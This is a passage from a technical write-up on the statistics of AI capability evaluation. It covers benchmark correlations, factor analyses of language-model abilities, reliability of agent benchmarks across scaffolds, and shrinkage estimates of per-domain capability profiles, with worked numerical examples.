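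For very small groups, an exact permutation test is safer. *Is Capability a Liability?* uses one for sets of ten or fewer related models, comparing the observed correlation with those from every possible ordering. Five models have 120 orderings, so even a perfect match between two rankings has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. With four models, the smallest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.083, so no result can reach the usual 5% level.

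Step 3 has to be separate because the observed scores already contain noise from the tasks, and redrawing the tasks adds nearly the same amount again. If a score's reliability is R, doubling its noise variance reduces the reliability to R/(2 − R), so 0.5 becomes 0.33 and 0.6 becomes 0.43. In the example with a true correlation of 0.9, the observed correlation is about 0.49, and the resampled ones centre on about 0.34. A percentile interval from these resamples would be too low, so the evaluator should use only their spread.

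Comparing two real benchmarks has much the same effect. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables for machine learning, calculates how far a ranking of methods on a limited set of tables would differ from the ranking on unlimited tables. Rankings from two independent benchmarks of the same size differ more from each other than from that ideal ranking, because both contain noise. In theory, the difference between them is about twice as large when the benchmarks are big.

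Combining steps 1 and 3 in one resample would also count the noise twice, just as redrawing both tasks and their runs does. Step 1 already covers most of the noise from tasks, but not luck that related models share, such as when several members of a family fail on the same website. Drawing whole families in step 2 accounts for this shared luck.

### What Epoch's correlations support

Epoch AI calculated Spearman correlations between pairs of benchmarks, using the models evaluated on both. It included only benchmarks that shared at least five models with each of the others. Epoch AI reports 15 benchmarks and an average correlation of 0.73 in its description of the analysis, but 17 benchmarks and a median of 0.73 in its summary.

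It also sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. According to the summary, the median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. The description of the analysis lists the two numbers the other way round. The summary is probably right, because its statement that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them only makes sense if 0.68 is the figure for different categories.

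Five shared models are too few to support a claim about the correlation between any single pair of benchmarks. If every pair had a true correlation of 0.73 and shared exactly five models, about one pair in twenty would have a negative correlation by chance, or around five of the 105 pairs among 15 benchmarks. Others would have correlations close to 1. Five is the minimum, and correlations for pairs that share more models will be more accurate, so the highest and lowest correlations in such a matrix will mostly be the noisiest ones.

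The average is more trustworthy because errors in individual pairs partly cancel, though not completely, since the same models appear in many pairs. The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 could depend on a few models. Resampling the models and recomputing both medians would test this.

Correlations also depend on how widely the models range in capability, and more data wouldn't remove that effect. Epoch points out that results for one of its benchmarks, METR's time horizons, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and that models so far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024. The average correlation of 0.73 is therefore good evidence that scores on different benchmarks have risen together as models improved, but much weaker evidence that a current model with a high coding score will beat its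 closest rivals at maths.

Epoch treats the agreement between benchmarks as a reason to combine them into one index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, but judging whether a single ability underlies them requires a factor analysis of the whole correlation matrix. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, but a high correlation is expected because each benchmark is part of the index. Correlating each benchmark with an index built from the others would be a fairer test.

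## How many separate abilities the data support

Factor analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per task. The analyst looks for a few unobserved abilities, called latent factors, that could produce all the correlations between the columns. Each task has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. With a single factor, the correlation between two tasks should equal the product of their loadings. If coding, maths and web use have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then coding and maths should correlate at 0.72, coding and web use at 0.63, and maths and web use at 0.56. The analyst finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and adds a second factor if one factor leaves large errors.

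For uncorrelated factors, the model is

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where R is the table of correlations, Λ holds the loadings, and Ψ holds the variance that each task shares with no other task. In the example, coding shares 0.9², or 81%, of its variance and keeps 19% to itself.

Principal component analysis is a simpler method related to factor analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of task scores that varies most across models, the second is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A component's variance is its eigenvalue. If ten tasks each have a variance of 1, a component with an eigenvalue of 7.5 accounts for 75% of the total variance. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that this amounts to a factor model with no error term, so noise and task-specific variation end up in the components. The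 two methods therefore give different percentages for the same data. In the three-task example, the factor accounts for 65% of the variance and the first component for 76%.

The data also only partly determine the factors. An analyst can rotate them, for example replacing "general ability" and "better at maths than reading" with "maths" and "reading", and the new pair will reproduce the correlations equally well. Analysts usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret.

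### Why few models make the answer fragile

A table of 27 tasks has 351 correlations. If only 29 models took the tasks, each correlation has the wide interval described earlier, and the errors are not independent, because one unusual model affects all 351. Chance can therefore produce groups of tasks that seem to belong together. Even if the 27 tasks were unrelated, the first component from 29 models would have an eigenvalue of roughly 3.5, or 13% of the variance. With ten unrelated tasks and 156 models, it would be under 1.5.

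When tasks outnumber models, the number of models limits how many dimensions the data can show. Scores from 29 models on 428 questions can show at most 28 independent dimensions, however many abilities the questions require. The correlation matrix for the questions also can't be inverted, so some standard methods that need its inverse fail to run.

### Checking the number of factors

Parallel analysis, which Horn published in 1965, compares the real eigenvalues with those from noise:

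1. Generate many random tables with the same numbers of models and tasks, but no correlations between tasks.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of each table and average them by rank: all the largest together, all the second-largest together, and so on.
3. Keep the real factors in order until one has an eigenvalue no larger than its random counterpart.

Kaiser's older rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, regardless of the number of models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used this rule, together with a threshold of 85% of the variance, to find eight factors in a table of 60 models and 44 tasks. A table of random scores that size would have about 18 eigenvalues above 1, so the rule gives little assurance that the smaller factors are real. The comparison doesn't show that all eight are noise, though, because a strong first factor leaves less variance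 from which noise could produce other eigenvalues above 1.

The analyst can then resample the models, repeat the whole procedure, and count how often it gives the same number of factors. A bootstrap resample of 29 models contains on average only 29 × (1 − (28/29)²⁹) ≈ 18.5 different ones, and the rest are duplicates. With 27 tasks, nearly every resample has fewer distinct models than tasks. The duplicates also make chance patterns look stronger, so a comparison with random tables of 29 separate models will tend to keep too many factors. One remedy is to draw 20 of the 29 models without replacement and compare the result with random tables of 20 models.

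Getting the same number of factors twice doesn't mean getting the same factors. Because rotation can change every loading without changing the fit, the analyst should compare the spaces that the factors span. Principal angles do this:

1. Find the direction in each space that comes closest to the other space, and measure the angle between the two directions.
2. Find the next closest pair, at right angles to those already used.
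3. Continue until one of the spaces has no directions left.

An angle of 0° means both analyses found the same dimension, and 90° means one found a dimension that the other lacks. The largest angle matters most, because almost any two tables of AI scores share one general dimension.

Maimon and colleagues refitted their model five times, leaving out a random 30% of the models each time, and the angles to the original solution stayed below 14°. Leaving out one task at a time moved the factors by at most 2.4°. They treat angles up to 25° as strong similarity. But each of the five refits used 42 of the original 60 models, so much of the agreement was due to this overlap. Splitting the models into two halves with no developer in common would be a harder test. Fitting six or seven factors instead of eight produced angles of 43° to 60°, so changing the number of factors affected the result far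 more than removing models did.

Parallel analysis has a weakness when the first factor is strong. It compares the second factor with the second-largest eigenvalue of a table that is all noise, although the first factor has already used up most of the variance in the real one. A modest second ability can easily fall short. Simulating data with one known ability avoids this:

1. Fit a model with a single ability to the real scores.
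2. Use it to generate hundreds of artificial tables of the same size.
3. Run the same analysis on each, which shows the results that one ability and chance can produce together.
4. Generate more tables with two or three distinct abilities and count how often the analysis detects them.

The last step measures the analysis's power. If an analysis would usually miss a second ability, its failure to find one means very little.

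### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, and found three. They interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). The three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Another measure of fit, on which lower is better and 0.10 is the usual limit, was 0.26.

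Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with only 29 models, so they checked the result with a Bayesian factor analysis, which estimates the number of factors from the data and assigns each task to at most one. It also found three factors, with much the same tasks in each. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one statistical method. But both analyses used the same models, so their agreement is little evidence that other models would also give three factors.

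The published factor scores give reason for doubt. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT davinci scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, while the next-highest model scored 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. One small model, InstructGPT ada, scored −4.00 on language modelling and accounts for more than half of the variance in those scores. About 13% of bootstrap resamples would contain neither of the two strong reasoners, and 36% would not contain the small model. OpenAI and Cohere made 17 of the 29 models, so the sample was also less varied than its size suggests.

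Ilić and Gignac (2024) used far more models. According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard of open models and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. They expected the factors to match a theory of human cognitive abilities, with separate factors for fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge and so on, but no statistical model with that structure fitted acceptably. The statistical model that did fit had a general factor behind every test, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

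In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. The first component, which was close to a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component emphasised maths and coding, and the third mainly programming. They used several components to predict how models would do on harder tasks.

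The strongest claim of a single factor comes from Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

### How much the choice of models and tasks explains

These results conflict less than they seem to. The 27 tasks in the 2023 study had an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component must account for at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the variance. Burnell and colleagues could therefore have reported one dominant component from the same data. Instead, they rotated the factors, which spread that shared variance over three correlated abilities.

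The choice of tasks also affects how many abilities appear. Three of the four tasks that defined the language-modelling factor measured how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and Ruan and colleagues list no benchmarks that measure this. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, tends to make it worse at such prediction. In the 2023 sample, tuned models scored lower on language modelling (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44), so we would expect a sample that mixed tuned and untuned models to show two dimensions. Ruan and colleagues used only untuned models in their main analysis but got similar results with tuned ones, which suggests that leaving out prediction tasks made more difference than leaving out tuned models.

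The ten benchmarks in the 2026 analysis are all standard measures of general capability, which favours finding a single factor. The method probably favoured it too. The first factor accounts for 75% of the ten units of variance, leaving at most about 2.5 for all the other components. In the standard form of parallel analysis, the second component would need about 1.3 units, more than half of what remains, to be retained. The analysis could therefore have missed a separate ability that affected only two or three of the benchmarks.

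Small factors can pass parallel analysis when the sample of models is large enough. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks, and parallel analysis kept five factors, although the largest accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Parallel analysis tests whether a factor is larger than noise, and noise shrinks as the sample grows, so the number of factors kept depends partly on the number of models. Many of the 4,395 models were probably near-copies of one another, which would make the smallest factors less certain than the sample size suggests.

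Like Epoch AI, all the studies found that scores on different tasks rise together, but they disagree about how many smaller differences remain after accounting for that shared trend. Each study used different models and tasks, and usually a different method, so nobody can say exactly how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the tasks. Ruan and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis depends heavily on the choice of models and tasks.

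### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject categories. Readers often treat its subject scores as measures of separate capabilities. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested whether they are. They gave 37 models the 513 multiple-choice questions that need no images, and kept the 29 models with usable answers to at least 95% of them. They then dropped the 85 questions that none of the 29 models answered correctly, which left 428.

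Their correlation table had the problem described above and ruled out a standard confirmatory factor analysis. They used simulated data instead. First they fitted a model in which each AI system has one ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

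They used this model to simulate results for 29 systems on 428 questions. In some data sets, every question depended on one ability. In others, the subjects fell into two or three groups, each with its own ability, and the correlation between these abilities ranged from 0 to 0.9. They generated up to 4,100 data sets in all and ran four tests on the real and simulated results.

The most sensitive test measured whether questions in the same category had similar patterns of right and wrong answers across the 29 models. Sharma and colleagues reduced those patterns to three principal components and found that the category labels explained 3.5% of the variance. In the simulations with one ability, the labels explained 3.1% on average by chance, and the real figure would have had to exceed 4.2% to be significant at the 5% level.

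The table lists all four tests. The last column shows each test's power when the abilities correlate at 0.8, given as a range if the power with two abilities differed from the power with three.

| Test | Real data | Average with one ability | One-ability simulations at least as extreme | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by category labels | 3.5% | 3.1% | 25% | 79% |
| Extra similarity between questions in the same category, in standard deviations | 0.016 | 0.006 | 35% | 55–72% |
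| Lowest correlation between ability in one subject and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 36% | 17–21% |
| Median rank correlation between subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.6% | 26–31% |

The first two tests would probably have detected separate abilities that correlated at 0.8 or less, and they found none. At a correlation of 0.9, the best test would have missed the difference about two times in three. Sharma and colleagues therefore conclude that the subject scores don't support claims of distinct capabilities, but that small differences between subjects remain possible. The third test adds very little, because it would usually miss a second ability even at 0.8. It does show why simulation is useful. With 29 models, a single ability produces a correlation of 0.81, which an analyst might otherwise take as proof that a subject score is redundant, or that it isn't.

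The fourth test did reject a single ability. Models' rankings changed more from subject to subject than in almost any of the one-ability simulations, and the result remains significant after correcting for the four tests. The median correlation was 0.43, which is typical of simulations whose abilities correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. But the first test detected abilities that distinct in every simulation and did not detect them in the real data, so none of the simulated structures explains both results.

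One possible explanation is that the simulations drew abilities from a bell curve, whereas most of the real models had similar abilities and two or three were well ahead. That would lower the rank correlations even if all the scores reflected a single ability. Another is that models differ in some way that cuts across the categories, which tests based on category labels can't detect. The result is a good reason to repeat the study with more models, but it doesn't show which subject scores, if any, measure a separate ability.

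Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with 36 models, including some that had answered as few as half the questions. The labels then explained 4.3% of the variance. This is just above the earlier cut-off, but that cut-off applies only to 29 models, and they didn't run new simulations for 36. The findings cover only about a fifth of the exam. Within that fifth, the questions measured ability much less precisely among the strongest models, which buyers are most likely to compare, than among average ones.

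### When a stable factor isn't an ability

Even a factor that passes every check may not represent an ability. Kearns argues that the general factor in these studies mostly reflects model size. A wide range of sizes would raise the correlations between tasks, as a wide range of general strength did earlier, and the factor would appear in every resample. Humans have no equivalent of a parameter count, which is one reason a method designed for people can mislead when applied to models.

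The evidence supports a weaker version of this argument. In the data on 4,395 models, size explained 47% of the variance in the largest factor. After Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In Ilić and Gignac's study, size explained only 25% of the general factor. Size is part of what the factor measures, but much of the correlation between tasks remains after controlling for size. Differences in training data or the ability to follow instructions might explain some of the rest.

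Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several abilities, and these in turn influence its scores. The analysis also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve along which they tend to rise with size. The dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors hold 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The rescaling caused this split rather than the addition of size, because a version with the same rescaling and no information about size gave almost identical shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns takes the split as proof that the general factor was an illusion, but an analyst can turn one large factor into two by changing the scale of the scores, which is another reason to be careful about counting factors.

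A real ability should also help predict results on tasks that the analysis left out. Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn and predicted the top fifth of its scores from the rest of the data. The new model had a lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19, and its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

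Maimon and colleagues also compared factor analysis with principal components. Each method's solution barely changed when they left out tasks or models. They took this as evidence that the factors were robust, but counted it against principal components as a sign that the method was insensitive to the structure of the tasks. Stability alone can't justify both conclusions. It shows that a pattern will probably reappear in similar models on similar tasks, but not what causes it.

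Finding out why scores on different tasks rise together takes an experiment. If coding and maths depend on the same ability, training a model only on code should also improve its maths, with no change in its size. All the studies here only observed finished models, so they can show which scores rise together but not whether improving one would improve another.

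## What makes an estimate steadier

If a capability profile is too unstable to use, an evaluator can collect more data or pool the existing data. New data help most when they address the largest source of error, but the data that are easiest to collect often don't. Pooling uses results from other domains or systems to adjust a score based on few tasks. It needs no extra runs, but it tends to make profiles look more ordinary than they are.

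### New tasks or repeated runs

Suppose a domain has n tasks and k runs of each. Let B be the variance between tasks, meaning how much the system's success rate differs from one task to the next, and let W be the average variance between runs of the same task. Then

variance of the score = B/n + W/(nk)

This is the earlier formula with the design effect, split into its two sources. Adding tasks reduces both parts, while repeating runs reduces only the second. The table uses B = 0.15 and W = 0.10, which could describe a system that solves about half the tasks in a domain.

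| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, one run each | 20 | 0.112 |
| 20 tasks, five runs each | 100 | 0.092 |
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 0.050 |

Using the 80 extra runs on new tasks cuts the standard error by more than half, while using them to repeat the original 20 tasks cuts it by less than a fifth. Even unlimited runs of the 20 tasks would leave a standard error of √(0.15/20), or 0.087.

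Repeated runs make more sense when new tasks are expensive to write. If writing a task costs as much as c runs, the whole design costs n(c + k), and for a fixed budget the variance is proportional to (c + k)(B + W/k). It is smallest when

k = √(cW/B)

If creating a task costs as much as ten runs, the best k with the values above is 2.6. A budget of 300 runs would then give a standard error of 0.096 with one run per task, 0.089 with three and 0.092 with five, so the exact choice hardly matters. If the tasks already exist, c is zero, and the evaluator should run every task once before repeating any. The only reason to repeat some tasks sooner is to estimate W, which requires at least two runs of some tasks.

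For a claim about the same 20 tasks, B drops out, and five runs per task reduce the standard error from 0.071 to 0.032.

### Ten runs of thirty questions

Researchers often compare models' mathematical reasoning on AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest with only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models on AIME 2024 20 times each, changing only the random seed. They did the same with two other maths tests and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Independent attempts at 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the upper end of that range is probably the gap between the best and worst seeds.

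They then averaged between one and ten runs of AIME 2024 to see how much the averages varied. The variation was extreme for single runs, still large for two and much smaller by ten. They recommend at least ten runs. The advice matters because several papers had reported gains from further training of one small model, and those gains fell within the range of scores that the original model produced with different seeds.

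Hochlehnert and colleagues call this averaging "bootstrapping", but that word usually means resampling results that already exist. In their examples, DeepSeek averaged 64 new runs of the model and the developers of DeepScaleR averaged 16. All of the added stability comes from those new runs.

Averaging ten runs divides the part of the standard error that comes from run-to-run variation by √10, or about 3.2. With W = 0.10 and 30 questions, that part falls from 5.8 points to 1.8. But with B = 0.15, the choice of questions contributes another 7.1 points, so the total falls only from 9.1 to 7.3. The score on these 30 questions is then much steadier than the estimate of ability at contest mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, did markedly worse on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one. More runs on the 2024 questions would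 not have revealed this drop, which Hochlehnert and colleagues compare to overfitting on earlier tests.

Lowering the temperature also made scores more reproducible, but it tended to reduce them. A score measured at a lower temperature describes a different set-up, so it is useful only if people will use the model that way. Hardware also affected scores. One model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

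### When more tasks stop helping

The formula with B and W covers one fixed system. A claim that one model is better than another, whatever software surrounds them, has to hold across scaffolds too. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational tests in 1972, extends the calculation to any number of such conditions. The analyst decides what to compare and which conditions the comparison should hold across, then estimates how much variance each condition contributes. These estimates are used to calculate how reliable other designs would be.

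*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to 22 agent benchmarks. Nine come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 runs of 54 models under 13 scaffolds, where the same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models. The other 13 come from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult agent tasks. These benchmarks have only three to eight tasks each, so they serve mainly as a check on the pooled results.

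For a benchmark with n tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/n + σ²(model × scaffold)/s + σ²(rest)/(ns)]

The term σ²(model × scaffold) measures how much the gaps between models change with the scaffold. If one model leads under a simple scaffold and trails under an elaborate one, this term is large. A scaffold that raises every model's score equally adds nothing to it.

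As n grows without limit, the two terms divided by n disappear and the scaffold term stays. The highest reliability that more tasks can achieve is therefore

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold)/s]

There is no such ceiling if the aim is to rank complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold. Differences between scaffolds are then part of what the evaluator wants to measure, and all the remaining error shrinks as tasks are added. Here are four of the nine benchmarks.

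| Benchmark | Complete systems | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software bugs) | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for systems and between 0.15 and 0.84 for models. Unlimited tasks would raise model reliability most on τ-bench Airline, by about 0.10 to a ceiling of 0.67. At that ceiling, the scaffold error is about half as large as the differences between models. Doubling the number of scaffolds would halve that error and raise the ceiling to about 0.80.

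The lowest figures are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, which is very little data for estimating how scaffolds differ. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models and got 0.15 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58). Reliability would also fall if the models were more closely matched.

### Spreading the same tasks more widely

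Hardy and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all nine benchmarks together. In this analysis a model's lead can vary with the benchmark as well as with the scaffold, so reliability gains two more error terms, both of which shrink as the number of benchmarks grows. Their average estimates, on the log-odds scale, are 0.608 for differences between models, 0.270 for model × benchmark, 0.130 for model × scaffold and 0.303 for the combination of all three. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks on a single benchmark, reliability can't exceed

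0.608 / (0.608 + 0.270 + 0.130 + 0.303) = 0.46

Using nine benchmarks divides the second and fourth numbers in the denominator by nine, which raises the ceiling on reliability to 0.76. The tasks add an error of about 4.06 divided by the total number of tasks. Ninety tasks, ten from each benchmark, would therefore give a reliability of 0.72, well above what unlimited tasks from one benchmark could give.

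Allowing for uncertainty in these estimates, Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The Harbor Index data showed the same general pattern. The researchers also estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark would be enough for a reliability of about 0.71 and would cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

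Two checks support the projection, though neither is strong. The first ranked the models on 500 random subsamples with 15 tasks per benchmark. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but some agreement is inevitable because every subsample is part of the full data. The second compared estimates of model ability from the joint analysis with results on four outside benchmarks. The average Kendall correlation was 0.79, against 0.46 for simple average scores, but three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and all four intervals for the improvement included zero.

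For a capability profile, this advice applies within each domain rather than across all of them. The model × benchmark term that pooling averages away is the tendency of some models to do unusually well or badly on particular kinds of task, which is what a profile records. Spreading 50 tasks over all kinds of work would therefore give a steadier overall ranking but no profile. Ten coding tasks from five benchmarks are better evidence about coding than ten from one, provided that all five test the same ability. Likewise, web tasks from ten sites are better evidence than the same number from four.

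### Shrinkage

When new tasks are too expensive, the evaluator can combine a domain's own score with a prediction, such as one based on the system's scores in other domains or on similar systems' scores in this one. The prediction is usually slightly biased, whereas a score on ten tasks is right on average but noisy. A weighted average of the two can have a smaller typical error than either.

Let σ² be the sampling variance of the observed score, and A the variance of true scores around their predictions. Then

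estimate = A/(A + σ²) × observed + σ²/(A + σ²) × predicted

The invented system solved five of ten web tasks, so σ² is 0.025. Suppose its results in coding and maths predict a web score of 70%, and such predictions typically miss by 10 points, so A is 0.01. The observed score gets a weight of 0.01/0.035, or 0.29, and the estimate is

0.29 × 50% + 0.71 × 70% = 64%

If the assumptions hold, the estimate's typical error is 8.5 points, compared with 10 for the prediction alone and 15.8 for the observed score alone. The prediction matters less as the evaluator collects more direct evidence. If the system had solved 50 of 100 web tasks, σ² would be 0.0025, the observed score would get a weight of 0.8, and the estimate would be 54%.

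Nobody knows A in advance, so empirical Bayes methods estimate it from many groups, such as the subjects in a big test. The squared gap between an observed and a predicted score contains the error of the prediction and the sampling noise, so the analyst estimates A by averaging the squared gaps and subtracting the average noise variance. If the result is negative, the analyst sets A to zero, and every estimate equals its prediction. The data therefore determine the width of the prior, which the analyst would choose in an ordinary Bayesian method.

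### How much shrinkage gained in practice

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of empirical Bayes on language models in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They divided each of twelve multiple-choice datasets into groups of questions by topic or task. They then drew small samples of questions and estimated the accuracy of four small open models in each group in three ways: from the group's own questions, from a regression on features such as the model's confidence and the content of the questions, and from the weighted average of the two. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full dataset.

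On average, the combined estimate's mean squared error was 30% lower than the direct score's and 20% lower than the regression's. In a separate experiment, every group had the same number of questions. The table gives each method's error as a share of the direct score's error, taking the median over datasets.

| Questions per group | Regression alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
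| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The direct score's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of questions, so with a ratio of 0.81, the combined estimate from ten questions is about as accurate as a direct score from twelve. This gain requires no extra runs, but an estimate for a ten-task domain is still imprecise. The combined estimate can also be less accurate than the direct score. On the text-generation tasks in BIG-bench, where most groups were large, its error was 0.0016, compared with 0.0010 for the direct score and 0.0195 for the regression alone.

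Fogliato and colleagues then removed features from the regression to see where the gain came from. Removing the models' confidence scores or identities raised the error most, while removing question content made little difference. The regression's predictions differed between models but hardly at all between tasks for the same model. Shrinkage therefore pulled each topic's score largely towards the model's overall level, which lowers the average error by flattening the model's profile.

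The intervals were about 20% narrower than those for the direct scores, and in most cases they contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time. Their 95% guarantee applies only to the average over all groups, so they can contain the true accuracy more than 95% of the time for typical groups and less often for unusual ones. Fogliato and colleagues warn against using such intervals to test individual groups, and say the method suits evaluators who care about every group equally but may not suit those who care about only a few.

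### Hierarchical models

More recent studies have built pooling into larger statistical models that estimate all the quantities together. A hierarchical model assumes that related quantities, such as the abilities of 54 AI models, come from a common distribution, and it estimates the spread of that distribution along with the abilities. It moves the estimates of poorly measured abilities towards the centre. Basic empirical Bayes treats a single estimate of the spread as exact, while a fully Bayesian hierarchical model allows for uncertainty about it. Allowing for that uncertainty matters when there are few groups, as in a profile of only five domains.

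Hardy and colleagues' joint analysis is a model of this type. They also fitted a separate hierarchical model to each benchmark, but these models had little data to pool. They shrank the differences between AI models so heavily that the resulting rankings correlated only weakly with the raw scores, at 0.11 to 0.34. In the joint analysis the correlations were 0.62 to 0.96, because AI models and scaffolds that appeared on several benchmarks supplied more information. Agreement with raw scores does not prove accuracy, since the analysis deliberately removes scaffold effects. Even in the joint analysis, many neighbouring AI models had close to a 50% chance of being in either order.

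### Profiles from the demands of each task

Prunty and colleagues pool information in their cognitive profiles by counting each item as evidence about every capability it requires, whereas a simple profile counts a task towards only one domain. Two language models rated the demands of 19,535 benchmark items on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers merged capabilities that items tended to require together, which left eight.

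For each capability that an item requires, the system has a margin, which is its capability on a logarithmic scale minus the item's demand. The method combines the margins as

log-odds of success = α − ln(average of e^(−margin))

where α is an overall intercept. The formula gives most weight to the weakest capability. Suppose an item requires memory, with a margin of 2, and planning, with a margin of −1. If α is zero, the predicted chance of success is 41%, whereas simply averaging the margins would give 62%. Fitting the model reverses the calculation. It finds the capabilities that best explain which items the system passed and failed, so a failure counts less against a system's memory if the item also required planning and the system is known to plan badly.

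Nobody knows the true capabilities of a real system, so Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated agents. They gave each agent a known profile, simulated its answers to the whole battery and estimated the profile from the answers. The agents' estimated strengths and weaknesses, measured relative to each agent's own average, correlated at 0.92 with the true ones.

The method recovered agents' average capabilities much better when all agents shared one intercept, α. The correlation with the true averages was 0.98 with a shared α and only 0.12 when each agent had its own. With separate intercepts, adding the same amount to all of an agent's capabilities and subtracting it from its α leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data can't separate the agent's average capability from its α. Sharing α also made the profiles more useful for matching agents to jobs, raising the rank correlation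 between estimated and true suitability scores from 0.14 to 0.91.

This test is favourable to the method because Prunty and colleagues drew the agents from the same prior that the method assumes, and used the same model to simulate the answers and to analyse them. They say the test does not establish whether real systems follow the model. A real system might fail for reasons that none of the eight capabilities covers, or the demand ratings might be wrong. The simulated agents also answered nearly 20,000 items, so the result does not show that a profile built from 50 would be reliable. Recovery was weakest for instrumental reasoning, at 0.76.

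The agents share only the intercept. A fuller hierarchical model could also use data from many systems to estimate how much each capability matters for success, which one system's results can't determine. Prunty and colleagues leave that to future work.

### What shrinkage does to an unusual system

Methods that pool information rely on the system being similar to those behind the prediction. If it isn't, the estimate will make the system look more ordinary than it is. Suppose a new version of the invented system solves six of the ten security tasks, while similar systems solve about 10% of such tasks. With A at 0.01 as before, the observed score gets a weight of 0.29 and the estimate is 25%. If the improvement is real, shrinkage has hidden most of it, and security is the domain where missing it would do the most harm.

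An observed score should typically fall within √(0.01 + 0.024), or about 18 points, of its prediction, but this one is 50 points away. A gap that large suggests that the system doesn't belong with the others, so the evaluator should run more security tasks before relying on the shrunken estimate.

Results also depend on what the evaluator pools. In the next table, the invented system's scores move towards their own average. The weight on each observed score is the profile's reliability, which was 0.80 with all five domains and 0.28 without security.

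| Domain | Observed | Shrunk, all five domains | Shrunk, without security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 74% | 66% |
| Maths | 70% | 66% | 63% |
| Web use | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| Data analysis | 40% | 42% | 54% |
| Security | 0% | 9% | – |

The profile is nearly flat without security. Including security adds one very low score that makes the domains seem to differ widely, so the method gives more weight to all of the observed scores. Neither column is simply correct, and five domains are too few to settle whether security should be included. The evaluator should decide what to pool before seeing the results.

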